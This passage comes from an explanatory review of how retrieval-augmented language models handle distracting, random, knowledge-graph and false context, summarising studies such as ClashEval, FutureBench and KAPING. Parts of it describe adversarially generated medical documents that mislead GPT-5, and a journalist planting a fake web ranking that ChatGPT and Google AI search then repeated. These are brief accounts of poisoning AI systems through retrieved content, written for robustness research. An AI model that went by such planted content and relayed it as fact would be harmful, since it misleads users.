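Here $a$ is the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the retriever returned nearly the same passages as usual. With $\lambda = 2$, the passages drifted off topic, and their average distracting effect was only 0.08. This retriever needs the answer in advance, so it can't be used to answer questions, but Amiraz and colleagues used it to collect varied distractors, which later served as training data for more resistant models.

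### The dispute over random text

If passages become safer as they move away from the topic, completely unrelated ones might do no harm at all. Cuconasu and colleagues reported something more surprising, that they can help. They took 10,000 queries from Natural Questions, put the gold passage next to the question, and filled the space before it with either distracting passages or passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was:

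| Passages added to the gold passage | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding fourteen random passages raised accuracy by about 2 points, but adding just one lowered it by almost 8, more than half the loss from a single distracting passage. Much of the damage in the first column of results may therefore come from adding any passage at all. The passage's relatedness accounts for the remaining 6 points, which is close to what Amiraz and colleagues later measured for hard distractors on several newer models.

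The benefit also depended on position and model. When the gold passage was farthest from the question, adding 18 random passages cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 34.7%. MPT gained accuracy in most arrangements, while Falcon-7B lost accuracy in all of them. The gain of "up to 35%" in Cuconasu and colleagues' abstract is relative, and comes from a test that used retrieved passages instead of the gold one. In that test, adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from the content of the added text.

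Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced these results in 2026 and found that they depended on the experimental setup. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, the program cut answers off after 15, and the input lacked the chat format the models were trained on. Under these conditions, Llama-3-8B answered only 14.6% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone, but 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With the gold passage alone, most of its outputs were blank lines with a note about the five-token limit, as on a form. The random passages helped mainly by preventing such outputs.

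Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, raised the output limit from five tokens to 100, and removed the option to reply "NO-RES". Five models now scored between 81.3% and 87.1% with the gold passage alone, and each lost 0.2 to 2.6 points with 14 random passages added. Under a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still gained 2.2 points from the random passages, but the other four models lost accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the effect arose because the original study had stored the models' parameters at low precision, since it persisted in Llama-2 and MPT at higher precision.

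Models trained to reason step by step also lose accuracy when they get random text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave seven of them problems from 11 datasets, either alone, with an unrelated document, or with a hard distractor that a language model had written for the problem. They removed any distractor that might help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored as follows on the three datasets that involve retrieval:

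| | No distractor | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | 65.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| Musique | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |

The random document lowered scores by at most 3 points, much as in the corrected experiment of Mazuryk and colleagues, while the hard distractor lowered them by about 50 points on two of the datasets. One exception was DeepSeek-R1, which lost 29 points on MultihopRAG with a random document and only 7 with a hard distractor. Random documents could also do more damage on tasks other than answering questions from documents. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 84.4% to 72.0%.

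In one of the most dramatic results from Lee and colleagues, a random document lowered the average score of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 64%. This figure needs some care because the average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can dominate, and the model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2% to 1.7%. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell by about 25%, which is still a lot for one irrelevant document.

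Researchers disagree about noise partly because they define it differently. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) divides noise into seven linguistic types and, according to Mazuryk and colleagues, shows that some of them can improve performance. Noise can therefore help or hurt, depending on its type. Definitions don't explain the dispute over random Wikipedia passages, because Cuconasu and colleagues and Mazuryk and colleagues used the same kind of passage, question set and scoring. The benefit mostly disappeared once the prompt and the length limit had changed. Padding a prompt with random text is therefore a poor way to improve a RAG system. A well-designed prompt gives a larger gain, and adding random text to it usually lowers accuracy slightly.

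### Near-identical records

Organizations often keep many versions of the same document, such as quarterly filings or successive drafts of a contract. These are almost ideal distractors, because each version has the right subject and the right kind of fact, and may differ from the gold passage only in a date and a few figures. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a test of this by the company Seekr, which asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements:

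| | Correct statement only | Correct statement with similar ones from other years | Search across all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 85.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 87.5% | 30.4% |

The middle column isolates the distracting effect, since the correct statement was always in the prompt. Seekr also traced which document had shaped each answer, and found models relying on a statement from the wrong year. Out of 80 questions, Llama answered eight fewer correctly and Qwen four fewer, so Qwen's decline could easily be chance. Both declines are in the direction expected from the work on hard distractors, and Llama's is similar in size to the losses found there.

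Most of the much larger fall in the last column came from retrieval, which often selected the wrong year's statement. These figures cover only the questions that the models answered, so they aren't fully comparable with the others. Statements that differ only in a year and some numbers will have very similar embeddings, which makes it hard for the retriever to find the right one. The same similarity makes it hard for the language model to use the right statement once it is in the context.

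### Reputable sources that do not match the question

A reputable source can also be a poor match. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedFact*, tested whether models could find errors in 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained exactly one. One text, for example, listed intermittent cardiac arrest among the symptoms of varicose veins. In some conditions the models also received three retrieved passages. These came either from the same encyclopedia and advice pages as the test texts, or from more authoritative sources such as journals and clinical guidelines, which matched the texts less closely. He and colleagues used the same retrieval method for both. They measured recall, here the share of the errors that a model located, and precision, the share of its reported errors that were real:

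| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no retrieval | 50.4% | 75.8% |
| With closely matched sources | 61.1% | 77.1% |
| With authoritative sources | 55.6% | 70.7% |
| XiaoYi, no retrieval | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| With closely matched sources | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| With authoritative sources | 68.6% | 68.0% |

The closely matched passages improved both measures for both DeepSeek-R1 and XiaoYi, a specialized medical model. The authoritative passages improved precision less and reduced recall compared with no retrieval. With them, DeepSeek-R1 located about 54 fewer of the 1,058 errors. He and colleagues suggest that loosely related references can make a model more likely to accept a claim that the references do not verify. This failure differs from copying a wrong answer out of a passage. A guideline on varicose veins that never mentions cardiac arrest does not contain the false symptom,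 but it may make that symptom look acceptable because it generally agrees with the rest of the text.

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a close match. The matched collection came from the same texts that He and colleagues used to build the test, so a retrieved passage could be a correct version of the text the model was checking. A hospital's system would rarely have that advantage. This overlap doesn't affect the finding that authoritative sources lowered recall, because that finding compares them with using no retrieval.

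## What goes wrong when the added knowledge is a list of entities or graph facts?

A graph fact, like a passage, can suggest a plausible wrong answer. A knowledge graph such as Wikidata gives each entity its own entry and stores facts about it as triples. A system that uses the graph has to find the right entry, collect the facts around it, choose among them and write them out as text. Each of these steps can mislead the model even if every fact in the graph is true.

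### From a name to a prompt

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) described KAPING, a simple method that later studies still use for comparison. Given "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", KAPING finds the entry for the novel, collects the triples attached to it and ranks them by how closely their embeddings match the question's. It puts the top ten at the start of the prompt, under a line that describes them as "meaningful to answer the question" regardless of whether they are relevant.

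Suppose the question is "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" and the correct answer is 12 February 1809. The program first links the name to a graph entry. The president's grandfather, born in 1744, was also called Abraham Lincoln, and if the program picks his entry, the prompt will contain a true birth date for the wrong man. Linking rules can be crude. The system in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) takes the first Wikidata search result for each name. The system in *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) keeps the best three matches by default, which makes it more likely to include the right entry but also lets in namesakes. Language models make linking errors too. In an example from *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025), a model given "Tiger lost the US Open" failed to use the name "Tiger" to choose the golf tournament over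 the tennis one.

Linking errors are harmful because every later step depends on the linked entity. On Mintaka, a set of complex questions, Baek and colleagues could answer 40% of questions from the collected facts when they used the correct entities, but only 22% when a program did the linking. With automatic linking, the accuracy of the small model OPT-2.7B fell from 32.9% to 26.9%, still above the 19.8% it scored without any facts. Better selection after linking can limit the damage. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) reports a test that replaced 20% to 80% of the correct entities with plausible mismatches. The paper's system kept 92.1% of its original score, while an older system, RoG, kept 80.5%.

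The second step collects facts around the entry. One triple says that Abraham Lincoln had a child, Robert Todd Lincoln, and following that link leads to another:

(Robert Todd Lincoln, date of birth, 1 August 1843)

This fact is true and gives a date of birth, but for the wrong person. The third step, ranking, may well keep it because it shares a surname and a relation with the question, while most facts about Abraham himself, such as his occupation, share only his name. If the graph lacks Abraham's birth date, Robert's could rank first. When Baek and colleagues used Wikidata as the graph, the top-ranked triple contained an answer for only 33% of questions in WebQSP, a set based on search queries, and 7.5% in Mintaka.

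The last step, turning triples into text, can lose information. The triple (United States, president, Abraham Lincoln) was true from 1861 to 1865. If the graph stores those dates separately and the program writes out only the three main parts, the fact looks current. Some formats also leave out the names of relations. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared seven formats on six models. The five that included readable names scored between 0.580 and 0.589 out of 1. The two that gave only Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received", scored about 0.50. If a language model writes the sentences, it can also change a triple's meaning. In *OMNIA* (2026), a model asked only to turn 500 candidate triples into sentences changed the meaning of 38 of them. Explicitly instructing it not to correct false triples eliminated these errors.

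Robert's birthday will probably not mislead a model that learned Lincoln's in training, since related-topic material was the least distracting kind in the passage experiments. The risk is greater with an obscure person, about whom the model may have learned nothing in training.

### How weak facts accumulate

If every entity has 20 neighbours, with one fact for each link, collecting facts up to two links away gives

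$$20 + 20^2 = 420$$

facts, not allowing for duplicates. Perhaps one of them is needed. A ranker that wrongly gave a high score to only 2% of the other 419 would still promote about eight distractors, almost enough to fill KAPING's ten places. A third link would add another 8,000 facts.

Real graphs can be much denser. Baek and colleagues report that 27% of WebQSP questions had more than 1,000 triples attached to their entities. *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (2024) used the 55,736 triples within two links of multiple sclerosis in a medical graph.

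Collecting only direct neighbours avoids most of this problem but misses many answers. When Baek and colleagues extended the search from one link to two, the share of Mintaka questions that the collected facts could answer rose from 40% to 62%. But the share with an answer among the ten highest-ranked facts rose only from 25.4% to 26.7%.

### Random facts about the right entity

Baek and colleagues also ran one of the earliest controlled comparisons of different kinds of graph fact. They gave 11 models no facts, ten random facts about the entities in the question, ten facts with common relations, or the ten that KAPING ranked highest. Four of the models had these accuracies on WebQSP with Wikidata:

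| | No facts | Random | Common relations | KAPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 23.9% | 37.2% | 30.8% | 49.5% |
| T0-11B | 44.2% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 48.5% | 52.1% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3 175B | 67.6% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 69.6% |

The random facts that helped the smaller models were still about the right entity, and ten of them included an answer for 23% of the questions. A model that answered few questions correctly without them could gain from this, while the largest GPT-3 already answered most questions correctly and had more correct answers to lose. It also lost about 5 points on Mintaka, but gained 2 points on WebQSP when the facts came from another graph, Freebase.

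When the facts KAPING retrieved did not include the answer, GPT-3 6.7B did worse than with no facts. Most models did best with five or ten facts, and the OPT models got much worse with 15 or 30. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and the study counts correct answers without separating hallucinations from abstentions.

*Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) likewise found larger models more susceptible to noisy or incomplete sets of graph facts. More recent results don't support this as a general rule. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a compact set of about 19 facts with 100 facts from another retriever, SubgraphRAG, on complex questions. Seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters gave about as many exactly correct answers with either set. Stronger models scored 3.5 to 7.6 points higher with the 100 facts,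 so the extra facts seem to have helped them more than they distracted them.

### Distractors beside the needed facts

The newer experiments suggest that loosely related triples do little harm when the prompt also contains all the facts needed to answer the question. Canedo gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 50 triples for each of 125 questions. On average, 23 triples formed the path to the answer, and the rest were true facts about nearby entities. Canedo scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer match the correct one. Replacing all the nearby facts with facts from an unrelated question changed the score by only 0.003, a difference chance could easily explain.

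This shows that nearby facts were no worse than unrelated ones, and another of Canedo's experiments makes it unlikely that both were harmful. On 77 questions, six models scored 0.752 with the path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, differences small enough to be chance. Going from 50 triples to 200 made no measurable difference either. But Canedo didn't choose the nearby facts for their resemblance to the answer, so few of them may have been as easy to mistake for it as Robert Lincoln's birth date.

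In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding related facts that could suggest a wrong answer. They built five versions of the graph facts for each of 4,028 multiple-choice questions, so they could change the evidence while keeping the question the same. One question asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The distractor version adds the French franc, labeled as a former currency, to the facts that lead to the euro. With all the facts in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B chose correctly 62.8% of the time without such distractors and 62.1% with them. When the retrieval system RAPTOR first selected material from the same facts, distractors lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 56.3%. They therefore seem to have lowered accuracy mainly during selection, perhaps by displacing facts the model needed.

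Jwa and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about how two people in a generated family story are related. The seven open models answered 56.3% correctly when given a compact set of facts chosen with rules about kinship. With the whole story, which included extra facts, accuracy was about 3 points lower, at 53.0%. With the same number of facts as the compact set but chosen by similarity to the question, the models got the wrong facts, and accuracy was about 13 points lower, at 43.2%.

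On WebQSP the gap looks much larger:

| Facts supplied | Exactly correct answers | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gold path to the answer | 64.6% | 425 |
| KAPING's most similar facts | 28.5% | 311 |
| All direct neighbours, up to 300 facts | 24.8% | 6,557 |

Distraction does not explain all of this difference. In Freebase, finding whom Lenin married takes two links, one from Lenin to a marriage record and one from that record to Nadezhda Krupskaya. A prompt with only Lenin's direct neighbours contains hundreds of facts but not Krupskaya's name.

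False facts can do much more damage than loosely related ones. In the family stories, the open models lost 32% to 42% of their accuracy when a single added triple contradicted the others. False triples can also misdirect the search. When *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) added plausible corrupted triples within two links of the entities in a question, several graph retrievers drifted away from the facts needed to answer it.

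### When a needed fact is missing

Removing one essential triple better tests whether extra facts encourage a model to answer without enough evidence. Pham and colleagues made another version of each question that removed such a triple but kept the related facts, so the correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer". Qwen3.5-35B chose it 55.4% of the time. The context didn't support the other answers it chose, though some may have been true answers from memory.

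Adding ratings to the prompt that showed which facts were most relevant to the question raised accuracy with complete evidence from 62.8% to 69.0%, but correct abstention when a needed triple was missing fell to 47.4%. The ratings drew the model's attention to facts that were individually relevant but no longer established an answer together. For the question about Paris, the remaining facts might still link the city to France when the fact linking France to the euro is missing. Better relevance ranking can therefore make unsupported answers more common when retrieval is incomplete.

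Canedo replaced all of a question's triples with those of another question. When the prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, their average score fell from 0.627 with the right triples to 0.231 with the wrong ones. Most of that fall came from losing the right triples, since the models scored 0.299 with none. The remaining difference of 0.068 is an uncertain measure of the harm done by the wrong triples, because the prompts with and without triples also had different instructions. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong triples (0.387) than with none (0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong triples.

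The models scored 0.005 with the wrong triples when prompted to use only the supplied facts. Canedo attributes this to the models declining to answer, which was the right response.

There is little direct evidence that extra triples increase hallucination. The closest case is in *Is Large Language Model Good at Triple Set Prediction?* (2024), where a model had to infer missing family relations from a set of triples and a rule. It based some of its reasoning on triples that didn't exist, and the problem was worse when it received the whole set than when it received only the triples relevant to the rule. This was a case study without hallucination rates, and the people had codes instead of names, which probably made the task harder. In medicine, *ReGraM* (2026) lowered a hallucination score from 46.2 to 26.4 by restricting reasoning to one region of a graph and using a component that reviewed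 each step. The review step may account for some of that improvement.

### Where graph facts help

Graph facts help most when the model hasn't learned the answer in training. Asked where the musician Alex Chilton died, GPT-3 made up a car accident in 1979. Given the triples that Baek and colleagues retrieved, it correctly answered New Orleans in 2010. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this with weak and strong models. Facts from a public medical graph changed scores on MedQA exam questions by at most 3.4 points. On invented facts that no model could have learned in training, the same method raised accuracy by 68 to 79 points, to almost 100%. Those questions were easy once the right fact was available, since a program without a language model could answer them too.

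Lists of real entities can also stop a model from inventing identifiers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models match medical terms to codes in SNOMED, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Without retrieval, 10.9% to 19.3% of their codes didn't exist, depending on the model and setup. With retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each invented only one code. A model can still give a real code for the wrong concept, and this measure doesn't count that error.

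The same limitation applies more strongly to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026). The paper reports fewer hallucinations in all five models tested when the models queried a graph instead of answering from memory. But it counts an answer as a hallucination if the answer includes something absent from the graph, and a query can return only what the graph contains, so much of the improvement follows from how the paper defines hallucination.

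A graph's advantage also depends on the task. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested several systems on company records. A graph system recognized the same entity across documents in all 15 attempts, compared with 6 of 15 for ordinary passage retrieval. But it got only 6 of 15 counting attempts right, while a system that wrote database queries got all 15. In one answer, the graph system correctly named Delaware but gave the count for a single company, 2,415, instead of the total, 62,504.

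### Do triples mislead more than passages?

Triples might mislead more than passages because they lack the surrounding text that would show how far to trust a fact or where it applies. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which a program may reduce to a triple saying that he did. Triples can also lose qualifications. Joshi, Sengupta and Ekbal (2024), in *From Hallucinations to Facts*, built a graph about the environment to make answers more factual. One of their sources cites an agency's estimate that water metering can cut consumption by 20% to 40%. The triple includes the figures but not the agency or the fact that they are an estimate, and the model's response then recommends metering as a way to achieve that reduction. Another of their triples, (Global electricity generation, HasNumericValue, 90%), doesn't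 show what the 90% refers to.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A triple states its subject explicitly, whereas a passage about Robert Lincoln might say "he was born in 1843" shortly after mentioning his father. Baek and colleagues argue that picking one triple is easier than searching a long document full of other entities. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* found that triples worked better than fluent text for questions that depend heavily on facts, though that result concerns useful facts, not misleading ones.

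The idea that triples mislead more than the original passages is still a conjecture. None of these experiments tests a model on the same misleading fact both as a bare triple and in its original passage, then counts the wrong answers. Canedo's prose format doesn't make this comparison either, because it only rewrites each triple as a short sentence without restoring the lost context.

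## What does a model do when a supplied fact is false?

A model usually repeats a false fact from the context if the fact is plausible and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. It often does so even when it can answer the question correctly without the context. A model that always relied on its parametric knowledge would avoid these errors, but it would gain nothing from retrieval when the facts are new.

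Which rule does better depends on the questions. Suppose that the context is right with probability $c$ and the closed-book answer with probability $m$. Always following the context gives an accuracy of $c$, and always following memory gives $m$. If the two go wrong independently, at least one of them is right with probability

$$1 - (1 - c)(1 - m).$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $m = 0.6$ this is 0.96, so a model that could tell which source to believe would beat both rules. The values also vary by subject. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that GPT-4o answered 9% of questions about recent news and 63% of questions about Olympic records correctly closed-book. With a correct document, it answered 97% and 92%. Relying on memory would therefore reduce accuracy much more for the news than for the records.

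### Swapped names

Early experiments suggested that models relied too much on memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages containing the correct answer and replaced that answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

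Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, then calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that gave the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share that gave the substitute. For a version of Google's T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had never appeared in training.

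The ratio leaves out the many responses that gave neither answer. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", a model answered "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such responses to passages with a substitute of the same type, and almost half contained an answer that was nowhere in the passage. A false fact can also lead a model to a wrong answer that the context doesn't support.

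### Coherent false passages

A swapped name can leave a passage that makes little sense. In an example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. When Xie and colleagues instead supplied coherent passages in support of a different answer, the same models usually changed their answers. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, with different mixtures of passages for and against the model's closed-book answer:

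| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| Two against, one for | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One against, one for | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| One against, two for | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 kept its closed-book answer about half the time even when only one passage supported it and two contradicted it. The order of the passages also mattered, though it shouldn't have. With one passage on each side, Google's PaLM 2 kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last.

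*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference between the 2021 and 2023 results to the quality of the evidence. Xie and colleagues tested more and less coherent evidence on the same models, so coherence matters. But coherence can't fully explain the difference, because the older models had also trained on some of the questions.

The low ratios in the first row show how readily the models follow a coherent passage, which is useful when the passage is right. They don't mean that GPT-4 was wrong 91% of the time. Its closed-book answers to PopQA were wrong almost half the time, so the opposing passage was sometimes true. For example, one model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The prompt also told the models to answer from the evidence.

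### How wrong a fact can be

To separate good changes of answer from bad ones, Wu and colleagues looked at cases where only the closed-book answer or only the document was right. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, with documents whose errors ranged from slight to absurd:

| | Followed a false document despite a correct closed-book answer | Followed a true document after a wrong closed-book answer |
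|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus followed false documents about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted true corrections just as often. A model can therefore reject more false documents without also rejecting more true ones.

Models rejected larger errors more often. When asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o accepted Sevastopol in place of the correct Simferopol, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, it accepted a document that gave 45 mg instead of the correct 30 mg, but rejected one that gave 300 mg. This tendency gives little protection against errors that a person would also miss.

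Models also followed the document slightly less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. For every 10-point increase in the probability a model gave its closed-book answer, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues then ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its confidence in other answers produced the same way, with or without the document, and chose the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model kept wrong closed-book answers about four times as often.

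However, context does not always influence a model most when the model is unsure. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that context has less influence on facts for which the model's own memory is inconsistent. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) explains that their study measured the shift in the probabilities of all possible answers, whereas *ClashEval* counts final answers. Their finding and *ClashEval*'s may therefore both be correct.

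### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still follow false passages. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, used 3,629 questions about dated events, so they could compare events from before and after each model's training data ended. Their main prompt let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to settle any conflict with the answer they believed correct. Mere obedience therefore can't explain the results. With a false passage, the models gave its answer this often:

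| | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |

The first column includes questions that the models couldn't answer closed-book. Lai and Huang report those questions separately, and their figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 followed the false passage on about 63% of the questions it could answer, and Llama 4 Maverick on about 70%. These rates are no better than GPT-4o's in 2024, although the questions and prompts differ. GPT-5.1 followed the false passage on at most 55% of the questions it could answer.

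The second column covers later events, for which the models had almost nothing to set against the passage. Without a passage, they correctly answered only 1% to 10% of these questions, so telling a model to put its own knowledge first would rarely give the right answer. But when a prompt told GPT-5.1 to check the passage and then answer from it, the rate at which it followed false passages about older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%.

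Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, also asked whether models tell the user about a conflict. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, false documents alongside multiple-choice questions that all five could reliably answer without them. The models usually chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are easy to spot. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer most often.

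Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. The models were misled most on the psychology questions, where they also flagged conflicts least. Responses that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, but Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes mentioned it and chose the false answer anyway. Gemini and the open models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so someone who read only the final response would miss some of these warnings.

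### True and false evidence together

Health questions show how much damage one bad document can do, and how far good ones can limit it. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used 49 questions about treatments, 22 of them about COVID-19. Each prompt contained a helpful document, a harmful one with wrong medical information that a person had written, or an adversarial one that a language model had produced to mislead. With neutrally worded questions, GPT-5 reached the right conclusion this often:

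| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Most damaging adversarial type | 2.6% | 31.1% |

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers took special care to train models to resist misinformation about COVID-19. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their questions and documents.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Without a document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general questions correctly when the wording assumed the truth, and 66.7% when it assumed the opposite ("My doctor told me that..."). These figures fell to 50.9% and 32.6% with a harmful document, and rose to 97.4% and 93.0% with a helpful one, which almost eliminated the effect of misleading wording.

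Helpful documents also protected against misleading ones, but they preserved most of the accuracy only when they made up most of the context. On general questions worded to assume the truth, GPT-4.1 was right only 1.7% of the time with the most damaging type of document alone. Adding one helpful document raised this to between 39% and 45%, depending on the order. Accuracy reached 100% with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, but was about 4% with eight of the most damaging passages and two helpful ones.

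Less severe errors may be easier to offset with additional documents. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to a false one, GPT-4o followed the false one 38% of the time, down from 58%.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, separated repeating a falsehood from abstaining. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from three retrieved passages, some of which contained altered facts:

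| Altered passages | Correct answers lost | Repeated an altered fact | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers only questions that the model answered correctly when given unaltered passages, while the last two cover all its responses. Fasolino calls the second column the "fooled rate", but the model abstained far more often than it repeated an altered fact. In some responses the model did both, quoting the false detail and then declining to commit to an answer.

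The prompt told the model to answer only from the context. The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly closed-book, but it abstained every time when given irrelevant passages. The results therefore show what happens when a model follows that instruction, not that it judged the altered passages to be correct. The test used only 37 different questions, so the percentages are rough. These results replace an earlier set in which the baseline, meant to be unaltered, contained an altered passage.

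### Invented news in AI search

Search products face the same problem with text that anyone can publish. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at a marketing agency, describes a case in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*. She asked the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news, and it described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that had never happened. Perplexity cited blog posts from two agencies that had made up the details. The story spread to other websites, and in 2026 ChatGPT and Google's AI search were still repeating it.

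Ray suspects that AI-written sites copy each other's errors until repetition looks like agreement. That would fit Xie and colleagues' finding that models tend to side with the majority of the evidence. But a single source can be enough to make a model repeat a false claim. In January 2026 Ray posted a report of another invented update, and within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented it as fact. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

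The BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported a similar test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. ChatGPT and Google repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google replied that results can be worse for "data voids", or topics with little reliable information, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them. Real news can also have very few sources when it first breaks.

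The New York Times commissioned the start-up Oumi to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers whose cited sources didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

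Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their SimpleQA results on a version that Google has checked. This addresses the first objection but not the second, since the checked version contains the same sort of difficult factual questions. The second objection matters most for the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which depends on every Google search producing an AI Overview and on the SimpleQA error rate applying to all of them.

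Oumi, which sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, checked every claim in an overview against the passages Google cited. It couldn't see what else Gemini had read, so its figures may count some claims as unsupported that had support elsewhere.

Some errors matched the cited source, and others contradicted it. One overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and cited a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another correctly linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. Telling the system to trust its sources more might have fixed the error about Ma, but not the one about the museum.

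### Is repeating a false source a hallucination?

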